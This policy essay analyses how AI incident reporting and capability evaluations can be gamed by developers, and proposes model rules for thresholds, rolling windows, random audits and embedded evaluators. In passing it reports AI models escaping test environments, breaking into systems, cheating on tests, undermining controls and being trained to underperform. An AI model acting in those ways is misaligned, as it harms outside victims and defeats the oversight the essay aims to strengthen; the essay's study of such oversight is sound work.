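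Automating measurement doesn't permanently prevent gaming if local interests can influence the people who run the machines. According to 2026 slides about the study *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, new collusive ties formed through procurement in Chinese pollution monitoring after a reform, and led to underreporting.

Anyone can sample the air that a street monitor measures, but an AI developer's logs are on its own computers, and the developer decides what the monitoring software records and how long to keep it. Automating those logs would reduce clerical errors but wouldn't make them independent. The closest equivalent to China's monitors would be software that copies the logs to an outside body as soon as it creates them, before anyone at the company classifies the events.

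### What an outside evaluator needs

Auditors in Gujarat depended on plants for their fees, but AI evaluators can depend on a developer even if they take no money from it, because they often need access to its models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies let evaluators use their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short testing periods and limited access that evaluators complain about.

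How an evaluator is funded also affects its independence. METR announced in an August 2026 funding update that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't depend on any single evaluation contract. The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has closer ties to the company it evaluates. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer's offices and systems. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

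Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm with a valuable partnership to protect has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a firm without one, though this doesn't show that Accenture's work will be biased.

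Evaluators also need to see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test shortly before public release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo is only partly an outsider here, since it evaluates models itself and would do some of the extra work. Still, its argument also applies to incident counts. An evaluator who receives a list of three incidents can check whether each one meets the definition, but needs the raw logs to find out whether the staff left any out.

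The developer has to still have those logs when the evaluator asks for them. Anthropic found its fourth break-in at least six months after it happened, in test logs that its first review had missed. If the company had deleted those logs after 90 days, nobody could have corrected the count. GovAI therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

An evaluator's right to publish is harder to settle, because developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some information. Details about how a company trains its models can be valuable to rivals and also relevant to the models' risks. Evaluators can also leak secrets unintentionally. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably ask for redactions, but control over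 the whole report would also let them remove unfavorable findings.

One partial remedy is to let evaluators describe what they couldn't see, so that readers can judge how much the gaps matter even if the missing material stays secret. Apollo Research has also proposed organizing evaluations around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions.

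Anthropic said only that the speed-up at the company was "less than a factor of 2". METR put it at 1.97, which shows why checking a specific claim can be useful. An evaluator who could only confirm that Anthropic's statement was true would have added much less information.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than any other developer has. METR had completed several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports before the company embedded any outsiders. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR could use five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

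In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The update's criteria for evaluators include expertise in how tests go wrong and no equity in the company they assess.

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant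 control over what outside reviewers could publish, so these terms are better than what the companies first wanted.

METR has no access to customer data, so it can't independently look for incidents that show up only in customers' conversations with Claude. It also can't see model architecture or legally privileged material, which may include discussions among the company's lawyers about whether an event qualifies as an incident.

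Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, and most others have less. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio has published a pilot review of one Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. This may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also means that whether SecureBio moves up a level depends on the company it is reviewing.

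### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo, and the research organizations Transluce and Goodfire. Their work covers much of what earlier sections described as hard to check from outside. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

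Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine whether models try to undermine the company's controls during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect such attempts. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

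Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. They will see many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, provides the computing power and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

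Transluce's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce learned something new about an unreleased model like the one that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, the finding would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not to the public. A developer could therefore keep embarrassing results from the public for as long as the model stayed internal, even if the evaluator was honest.

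Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Critics make the same complaint about OpenAI's whole program. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. These details are in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

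Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, and considers all four groups good choices. But he thinks the program falls short of Altman's pledge and worries that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge. It is hard to judge from the pilot whether he is right. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the terms of that assessment will be better evidence.

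### What the law requires

All of this access is voluntary. So is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro, OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of keeping that pledge. A company could end such assessments without breaking any law, unless it had misled someone about them.

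From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess their internal controls and whether they have substantially complied with the state's AI safety act, according to the National Law Review. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send them to the state.

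The developer still chooses its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Gujarat's auditors also needed qualifications and risked losing their licences for false reports, yet they falsely reported nearly three in ten readings as within the limit. Illinois has some advantages, since developers must publish the results and the state has only a few developers to watch. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, which random repeat checks by the state would weaken.

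California relies more on its officials to verify what developers disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support that approach but conclude that the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation. One of them works at Transluce, which would be part of such a system. Governor Newsom's November recommendations would add independent testing, but they have no legal force yet.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from the developer. It can do so when the developer's documents aren't enough, or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. These powers, which took effect in August 2026, come closest to the Gujarat reform because the regulator picks who measures, rather than the company.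 But the Office isn't required to use them. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent external investigation, so an incident report doesn't automatically trigger an inspection either.

| Arrangement | Who picks the outsider | Who controls publication | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Under way since October |
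| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic must approve | One pilot review published, another under way |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, subject to redactions and only for released models | Agreed, due to start in December |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company and its evaluator | Voluntary pledge |
| Illinois audits | Developer | Law requires a summary and a redacted report | Law passed, audits start in 2028 |
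| EU evaluations | AI Office | AI Office | Power in force, use optional |

So far, the arrangements that give evaluators the most access depend on the developer's consent, while the compulsory ones either haven't started or let officials choose not to use them.

### Victims, employees and courts

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents came from outside these arrangements. GovAI notes that recent cases became public through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

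Victims' reports are useful because the developer can't control when victims notice an attack or how they classify it. Hugging Face published its account of the July breach before OpenAI disclosed its own role. Comparing a developer's incident list with other companies' reports could therefore reveal missing entries. But victims notice only some incidents. The false murder tip from one of Anthropic's models stayed in a website's records as spam for more than two months before Anthropic itself found it.

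Employees can see things that neither victims nor evaluators can, such as why a meeting moved from 28 March to 2 April. Illinois's act protects covered employees who report violations or serious risks to public safety, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Protection matters most when employees talk to outsiders, because an employee who thinks a test was rigged may not trust an internal channel.

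In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but fear of dismissal could keep employees silent even if OpenAI's account is correct.

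Courts may eventually produce an independent count of incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Nobody is known to have been injured in that breach, so Bonta is evidently using a broader standard than SB 53's loss-of-control clause, which requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI can contest both the standard and the individual incidents, and the state will have to produce evidence for them.

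## How should thresholds, windows and consequences be written?

Even an honest outside evaluator has to apply the rule as written, so if the rule counts incidents by report date, the evaluator's count will have the same weakness as the developer's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the basic difficulty that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp line. Policymakers have to compromise between the danger they care about and the quantity they can measure. Better wording can't remove that problem, but it can block particular ways of staying below the threshold, though this usually means more false alarms or more work.

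### Which incidents count, and for how long

Counting incidents by the date they happened, over a rolling 90 days, stops a developer from moving them between quarters. It also makes the rule stricter. Suppose a developer has one incident a quarter on average, at random times, and the threshold is three. Over a year, the chance of reaching three in at least one calendar quarter is about 28%. With a rolling window it is about 44%, because three incidents close together count even if they fall in different quarters. Some of the extra inspections will go to developers whose incidents happened close together by chance.

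The best window length depends on how quickly the technology changes. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal modeled on bank regulation, suggests matching the window to the time AI capabilities take to double, which would mean weeks to a few quarters.

An incident should stay in the count after the developer closes it. Otherwise, a quick, narrow repair will be enough to avoid an inspection. But this means a thorough repair doesn't lower the count either. The rule can still reward thorough repairs by ending the inspection early if the inspectors confirm that the cause is gone.

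Grouping related incidents is harder, because it lowers the count but raises the severity. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act includes a rule on combining financial firms' related computer failures. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Act's measures of severity include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. Five failures that cost €30,000 each would stay below the loss threshold separately but exceed it together, at €150,000.

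The choice of grouping stops mattering if an incident's weight is proportional to its harm. Suppose every €10,000 of losses adds one point. The five failures then add 15 points, whether the firm files them as five events or as one. The general condition is

w(a + b) = w(a) + w(b)

where w(a) is the weight that the rule gives to an amount of harm a. Severity grades from 1 to 5 don't meet this condition, and neither do simple counts. But a points scale requires somebody to convert injuries, stolen data and broken systems into one unit, and a near miss would score nothing unless the rule gave it a fixed number of points.

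A cruder rule would count every event separately but judge the severity of related events by their combined harm. One faulty agent could then produce a huge count overnight, so the rule would need to treat everything an agent does in a single run as one event.

Some triggers shouldn't require harm. Gomez and colleagues would drop that requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm it causes. Developers would then have to report stolen weights before anyone is injured, and they would have less room to dispute what caused an injury. Officials would receive more reports, many about events that led to no harm. The trigger also has to be an event that shows up in logs, such as an agent entering a system without permission, because a trigger such as "dangerous behavior" would let the developer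 decide what counts.

For harms without a clear beginning or end, Gomez and colleagues suggest a tolerance. Financial firms already compare their fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. AI developers would first need common definitions, because nobody can compare OpenAI's figures on users' mental health with Anthropic's on "disempowerment potential" in conversations. The baseline also has to stay fixed. If a rule allows a 10% rise on the previous quarter, a rate that rises by 9% every quarter will never trigger it but will almost double in two years.

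### Steps instead of a cliff

A single large consequence creates the strongest temptation to game a rule. In the first section's example, extra oversight costs $10 million, gaming costs $200,000 and the chance of being caught is one in ten, so only a penalty above $88 million makes honesty cheaper. Now suppose the regulator divides the same oversight into ten steps that cost $1 million each. In millions of dollars, gaming one step pays only if

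0.2 + 0.1 × (F + 1) < 1

A penalty F of $7 million is enough to remove the advantage if the developer games one step at a time. A developer that could hide all its incidents for the cost of hiding one would be just as tempted as before. Having ten thresholds also gives developers and officials ten cutoffs to dispute.

Small steps can be too slow in an emergency, so they need an exception. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulated regulator that responds more strongly at incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The regulator must normally wait between interventions, but it investigates critical incidents immediately.

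Mehta similarly combines slow and fast triggers. The basic level of oversight depends on measurements over a recent period, so a developer gains less from a single well-timed result. If the rule averages four quarterly scores, lowering one by eight points lowers the average by only two. Because averaging also dilutes a sudden increase in capability, one dangerous test result can trigger tighter controls immediately.

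Consequences also jump at that fast trigger, so developers will have a reason to stay just below it. The trigger therefore shouldn't depend only on a test that the developer both runs and scores.

### Fixing the test before the result

If a developer has to file its tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring method before a test, it can't choose them after seeing the scores. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a rule set in advance on how to treat cheating would have settled which of METR's three estimates counted.

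The drawback is that the developer may have to keep using a bad test. If reviewers find tasks with broken answer keys, they should be able to remove them, provided that the threshold is a share of the valid tasks and the developer publishes the results with and without the removed tasks.

Fixing the method doesn't help if the developer chooses a lenient one. Banking regulators face the same problem because large banks may use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, and the result helps determine how much capital they need. Banks gamed these calculations by choosing favorable assumptions. Mehta describes one response from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. A bank's own figure can't reduce its counted risk below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method:

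counted risk = max(bank's own figure, 0.725 × standard figure)

If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own model gives €55 billion, the regulator counts €72.5 billion. An even lower figure from the bank's model would not reduce that amount. If the bank's model gives €80 billion, the regulator counts €80 billion.

Mehta's AI version would have developers publish their own estimate of a model's risk beside one from standard scoring tables, so that outsiders could see how far the two differ. But Mehta acknowledges that nobody can audit AI capabilities the way they would audit a balance sheet, and that a system of ratios and tiers could give false assurance.

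The 27.5% discount makes little sense for capability tests. A bank may know its borrowers better than a standard formula does, so its lower figure could be the more accurate one. A developer's lower capability score doesn't have that advantage, because a model that averages 22 solved tasks with an outside tester has shown that ability, even if the developer's own test produced an average of 15. The rule can use the higher of the two averages, but each side should run the test several times first, or luck will inflate the higher score.

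### Checks that the developer can't schedule

The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar of the days on which many of its particle monitors will take readings, usually one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data and found that particle pollution around these monitors was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared after a monitor shut down permanently.

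The gap was larger than average near the legal limit. It was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and it disappeared when pollution had been far below the standard. Local governments were also about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue warnings asking residents to drive less or save energy. The monitors' readings were accurate, but they came from days on which people had made a special effort to reduce pollution.

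Checking more often reduces this problem. At sites with readings every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, though Zou found a response at some of those sites. An older government estimate put the annual cost of a site at about $21,000 for readings every sixth day and $41,000 for daily readings.

Known test dates can also affect who takes the test. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, studied 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two pupils. Schools always punished weaker pupils more harshly than stronger ones, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period, and only in the grades that took the test. A developer could similarly keep its most capable model out of use until the evaluators left.

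When checks are rare, unpredictable ones can deter less than announced ones. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) explains this using drivers and police. If police are rare and drivers don't know where they are, the expected fine on any stretch of road may be too small to deter anyone. Announcing where the police are at least makes drivers slow down there.

Suppose a developer saves $100,000 each week it skips proper monitoring, but an inspector who visits during such a week fines it $1 million. The year has 50 working weeks.

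| Weeks inspected | If the dates are public | If the dates are secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Proper monitoring in 2 weeks | No proper monitoring, since the expected fine is $40,000 a week |
| 6 | Proper monitoring in 6 weeks | Proper monitoring in all 50 weeks, since the expected fine is $120,000 a week |

Secret dates work better once

(weeks inspected / 50) × fine > weekly saving

The regulator needs more than five inspections a year if the fine is $1 million, but two are enough if it is $3 million. A regulator that can't fund enough inspections at either fine may do better to concentrate the ones it can. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that short, intense bursts of policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime.

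A regulator can run some AI tests without a surprise visit. The developer can keep dated copies of its models and logs, and the regulator can later choose at random which ones to examine. The developer then has to behave as though the regulator might examine any week. The copies take up a lot of storage, and the saved models become another target for thieves.

### When the evidence is missing

Random selection works only if the developer can't lose the selected records. Some American local governments, which run many of their own pollution monitors, seem to have skipped readings when they expected bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors shut down on days when the same governments issued air-quality alerts. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

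Mu and colleagues consider estimating the missing readings as a way to deter this. A simple version for incidents would assume that the missing days were like the others:

adjusted count = recorded incidents × (days in window / days with complete logs)

A developer with two recorded incidents and complete logs for 60 of 90 days would have an adjusted count of three. But if the missing logs are from the developer's worst days, this correction is too small. To remove the incentive to lose logs, the rule has to assign the missing days a higher incident rate than the logged days.

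For capability tests, the equivalent is to presume that a model has crossed the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. A skipped, rushed or badly run test then no longer helps the developer. Mehta's proposal does something similar by tightening controls on models that experts have tested less. It weights each hour of testing by the tester's access and independence. Under the weights Mehta offers as placeholders, 100 hours through an ordinary public interface would count as 20, while 100 hours with full access to the model's internals would count as 100, assuming equally independent testers.

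A presumption will sometimes penalize a developer for an accidental software failure, and it is hardest on small developers that can't easily pay for a test. It is fairer if developers can quickly remove the presumption by completing the missing work.

### Passing by mixing two failures

Even if a rule's tests are sound, a developer may be able to pass them by combining models that would each fail. Suppose a regulator requires every AI service to refuse at least 60% of dangerous biology requests and 60% of dangerous hacking requests.

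| Service | Biology requests refused | Hacking requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 40% | Fails |
| Model B | 40% | 100% | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 70% | 70% | Passes |

If users send 100 requests of each kind, each of the three services answers 60 dangerous requests on average, so the mixture is no safer even though it passes.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer that pays a fee to enter the market and receives a license whose value depends on its test evidence. Ideally, a developer that breaks the rule can't expect to recover the fee, while one that complies can expect to make a profit. The paper proves that a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can achieve this if and only if the forbidden results form a "credal set", meaning a closed and convex set of probability distributions.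 Convexity means that every mixture of forbidden results is also forbidden.

Checklists usually fail this condition, because failing any one item makes a service forbidden, yet a mixture of services that fail different items may pass them all. The regulator could forbid every result that such a mixture can produce. In the example, a service's refusal rates for the two kinds of request would then have to add up to at least 160 percentage points. This rule stops the random mixture, but it also excludes an honest model that refuses 75% of each kind.

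Alternatively, the regulator could require the average refusal rate to exceed 70%. All three services in the table would then fail, and mixing them wouldn't help. But a model that refuses 100% of biology requests and 45% of hacking requests would pass, despite its weakness on hacking. So the regulator has to exclude some good models, let strengths offset weaknesses, or inspect the service to see whether it contains several models.

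The theorem assumes that developers respond rationally to expected profits, and it covers only mixtures of forbidden models. A developer could also mix a dangerous model with a harmless one. If a service sends half its requests to a model that solves 55% of hacking tasks and half to one that solves 5%, the average is 30%, or 12 tasks out of 40. But an attacker who tries twice has a 75% chance of reaching the stronger model at least once. A capability test should therefore examine the strongest model in a service separately.

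### Clear thresholds or vague ones?

If developers don't know exactly where a line is, they can't stop just short of it. He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, tests this idea in a computer simulation of 80 firms that learn by trial and error. They choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly ignoring it, and they copy profitable rivals. The main measure is "boundary mass", the share of firms whose actual conduct is just inside the legal limit:

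B = share of firms with 0 ≤ θ − r ≤ 0.045

Here r is the risk a firm creates and θ is the limit, which starts at 0.58. The simulation ran 30 times for each kind of rule, with these average results:

| Rule | Boundary mass | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Clear, with regular updates to the limit and audit rate | 0.409 | 0.194 |
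| Clear, with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 |
| Clear, with anti-gaming measures | 0.380 | 0.177 |

The anti-gaming measures partly randomize which firms are audited and trigger a review when signs of harm appear, while keeping the expected number of audits within the same budget. In a smaller set of runs, removing the harm trigger raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomization raised it only to 0.179. Harm was 0.196 in a version that simply added a third more audits, almost the same as without the harm trigger.

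These data are synthetic. The author chose the costs, profits and harms of each strategy, and assumed that clear rules help firms copy one another's tricks. Those assumptions are enough to produce clustering near a limit, but the simulation does not estimate how real companies behave. Even with the anti-gaming measures, about 80% of the simulated firms used strategies at the edge of the rules or beyond.

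Even taken at face value, the results are awkward for supporters of clear rules, because harm was slightly lower under the vague rule than under the best clear one. They also cast some doubt on Mehta's argument that moving thresholds are harder to game. Regular updates reduced harm a little, but their effect on clustering was too small to distinguish from chance.

The simulation's result for vague rules probably doesn't transfer to AI. Vague wording can deter a developer only if somebody else decides what it means. In the simulation, firms don't know how the regulator will interpret a vague rule. An AI developer usually interprets the rule first, so it can choose between readings. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI read its own ambiguous sentence in the way that required fewer safeguards.

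The stronger case is for a clear rule with unpredictable checks. The developer should know which events count, where the threshold is and what happens when it is crossed, but not which week's logs or which saved model the regulator will examine. The test tasks can stay secret too, since a developer could train a model to do badly on tasks it knew in advance. Similarly, He advises regulators to choose whom to review at random, without creating hidden law, and normally to respond to signs of harm with a review instead of automatic liability. Firms should also be given reasons for a decision and be able to contest it.

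The harm trigger accounted for most of the effect in the simulation, but it works only when the regulator can see the harm. For AI, it would therefore also have to respond to near misses.

### A model rule for incidents

The numbers in this rule and the next one are placeholders. A legislature would need real incident and test data to set them.

1. *An event counts if a frontier model causes serious harm, enters a system without permission, escapes its test environment, interferes with monitoring, or affects an outsider by exceeding its operator's limits. This applies during training, testing, internal use and public release.* The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would both count. So would many trivial events, and the agency would need enough staff to sort them.

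2. *Everything a model does in one run, up to 24 hours, is one event. Events with a shared cause count separately, but the agency adds up their harm when judging severity.* The developer can't lower the count by merging events or lower the severity by splitting them. The 24-hour limit stops it from treating months of activity as a single run.

3. *Events count by the date they happened, over a rolling 90 days, even if the developer has closed them. The agency may act on a threshold crossed within the past year.* Anthropic's fourth break-in, which the company found at least six months late, could still count. Developers would have to keep their logs for at least a year.

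4. *One event requires a report within 72 hours of the first record of the facts by staff or monitoring software. Two events give the agency access to the logs, three bring an inspection and five bring a resident inspector. A severe event goes straight to the last step.* A slow legal review can't delay the deadline. Early reports will contain mistakes, so the developer also has to send corrections.

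5. *Each week with incomplete logs counts as one event, unless other records show that nothing happened.* Losing the logs no longer brings the count to zero. A developer that hid three events in one week would still reduce its count by two, so deliberate deletion needs a separate penalty.

6. *Extra oversight ends after 90 days below the threshold, or sooner if inspectors have tested the repair and checked for the same fault elsewhere.* This keeps a reward for thorough repairs, but inspectors need the skill to judge them.

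### A model rule for capability tests

1. *Before each test, the developer files the tasks, tools, number of attempts and runs, treatment of cheating, and threshold as a share of valid tasks. Later changes apply only to later models, except for corrections that the regulator approves.* The developer can't pick the most convenient method afterwards. The regulator has to be able to approve corrections quickly, or a broken test could hold up a harmless model.

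2. *The test covers the most capable version in use inside or outside the company, with its refusals removed as far as possible. If a service combines several models, the test covers each one.* This prevents an early checkpoint, a cautious version or a random mixture from standing in for the real thing. It also requires strict security, because the test version will have fewer safeguards than the public one.

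3. *The score is the developer's average or an outside tester's average, whichever is higher.* Weak elicitation by the developer no longer lowers the result. Some harmless models will cross the threshold by luck, especially if the two sides do only a few runs.

4. *At 40% of tasks, the developer starts testing every month and prepares the safeguards. At 50%, it may not use the model further until the safeguards are in place.* The first step gives the developer time to prepare. It won't help if a new model jumps past both thresholds at once, so the second step applies even to a model that never triggered the first.

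5. *At least six times a year, the regulator chooses saved models at random and has an outside tester examine them.* Developers can't prepare a special version for a known date. Six tests may be too few if the penalty is small, as the inspection example shows.

6. *The threshold counts as crossed if the last full test is more than 90 days old, or if the outside tester had less than 20 working days or lacked the promised access. A completed test removes the presumption.* Delay and poor access now work against the developer. The regulator must make sure that enough testers are available, or developers will pay for a shortage they didn't cause.

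7. *The regulator may also find that a model has crossed the threshold because of other strong evidence, such as a real attack. It must give reasons, and the developer may appeal.* This is the one deliberately open-ended clause, for dangers that the filed tasks failed to measure. The regulator makes the first reading, so the developer can't use the loose wording to excuse itself.

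## Do stricter triggers make companies report less?

The model rule for incidents triggers an inspection of any developer with three events in 90 days, so every honest report brings the developer closer to an inspection. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more to report than one that barely looks.

Suppose two developers each have six qualifying events a quarter on average. Staff at the first find 80% of them and staff at the second find 20%, and both companies report everything they find. On the Poisson model used earlier, the first developer has an 86% chance of reporting at least three events in a quarter, and the second 12%. Their models are equally dangerous, but inspectors will mostly visit the company with better monitoring. Under such a rule, Anthropic's July 2026 review of its own test logs, which turned up three break-ins, could have brought an inspection.

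### When silence is cheaper

A developer that finds an incident has to decide whether to report it. Let C be the cost to the developer of one more counted incident, p the chance that somebody else discovers an incident it kept quiet, and F the penalty for concealment. A concealed incident still counts once it comes to light, so a developer that cares only about money will report when

p(F + C) > C

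C depends on how close the developer already is to the threshold. Suppose an inspection costs it $10 million, and it expects one further incident on average while the new one still counts. If it already has two counted incidents, reporting a third brings the inspection for certain, so C is the full $10 million. If it has none, the report makes a difference only if exactly two more incidents follow. The chance of that is about 18%, so C is about $1.8 million. With a penalty of $20 million, the choice looks like this:

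| Incidents already counted | Cost of reporting another | Expected cost of silence, p = 10% | Expected cost of silence, p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8 million | $2.2 million | $8.7 million |
| One | $3.7 million | $2.4 million | $9.5 million |
| Two | $10 million | $3.0 million | $12 million |

When the chance of discovery is 10%, the developer reports its first incident and then stops, so the agency sees a count of one and has no reason to worry. At 40%, the developer reports all three. But if the agency doubled the cost of its inspections to $20 million each, the developer would hide the third incident even at 40%, because silence would cost it only $16 million. So a stricter consequence can reduce reporting unless the chance of discovery or the penalty for concealment also rises.

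The agency could also make prompt reports less expensive for the developer. At a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the third incident costs $3 million on average. If the agency brought the cost of promptly reporting it slightly below that, perhaps by shortening the inspection, the developer would save money by reporting.

### How large the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the general case. In their model, a person who has done something harmful can report it and pay a sanction r, or stay silent and risk a larger sanction s, which the authority imposes with probability p. The person reports if

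r ≤ p × s

In the example, s is $30 million (the penalty plus the inspection) and p is 10%, so r can be at most $3 million. The discount therefore has to be at least s(1 − p), or $27 million.

The discount doesn't weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. An incident sets the developer back $3 million either way, as an expected loss from staying silent without the discount or as a certain loss from reporting with it. A safeguard that costs $2 million and prevents the incident is therefore worth buying in both cases. If r fell to $1 million, the safeguard would cost more than it saved, and the developer would have more incidents and report them all.

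Kaplow and Shavell show that the authority saves money too, since it doesn't have to investigate people who have already confessed. In a version of the model with several kinds of harmful act, the best policy is to examine most often the people who report nothing, and never to examine those who report the worst acts. A count trigger does nearly the opposite, partly because examinations in the model serve only to catch lies, whereas AI inspectors also need to find out why an agent escaped and whether the repair works. An AI regulator therefore can't exempt honest reporters from inspection, but it could aim more of its random checks at developers with surprisingly few reports. It could also lower C without inspecting less, for instance by paying for the inspections.

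The discount should also shrink as evidence builds. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large discount to someone who confesses when the police know little, and a small one to someone the police have nearly caught. By that reasoning, a developer should get a smaller discount once its victim has gone public. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The statement was still useful because it identified whose models were responsible.

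Kaplow and Shavell write that discounts are often modest in practice, even where punishment is far from certain. Some people also underestimate the chance of punishment, and others don't know they have anything to report, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is regulated. A discount can't get a developer to report incidents it hasn't noticed.

### Do real companies respond this way?

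Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries. People and companies commonly give fear of liability and legal uncertainty as reasons for not reporting. In one survey the review cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, though some might not have followed through.

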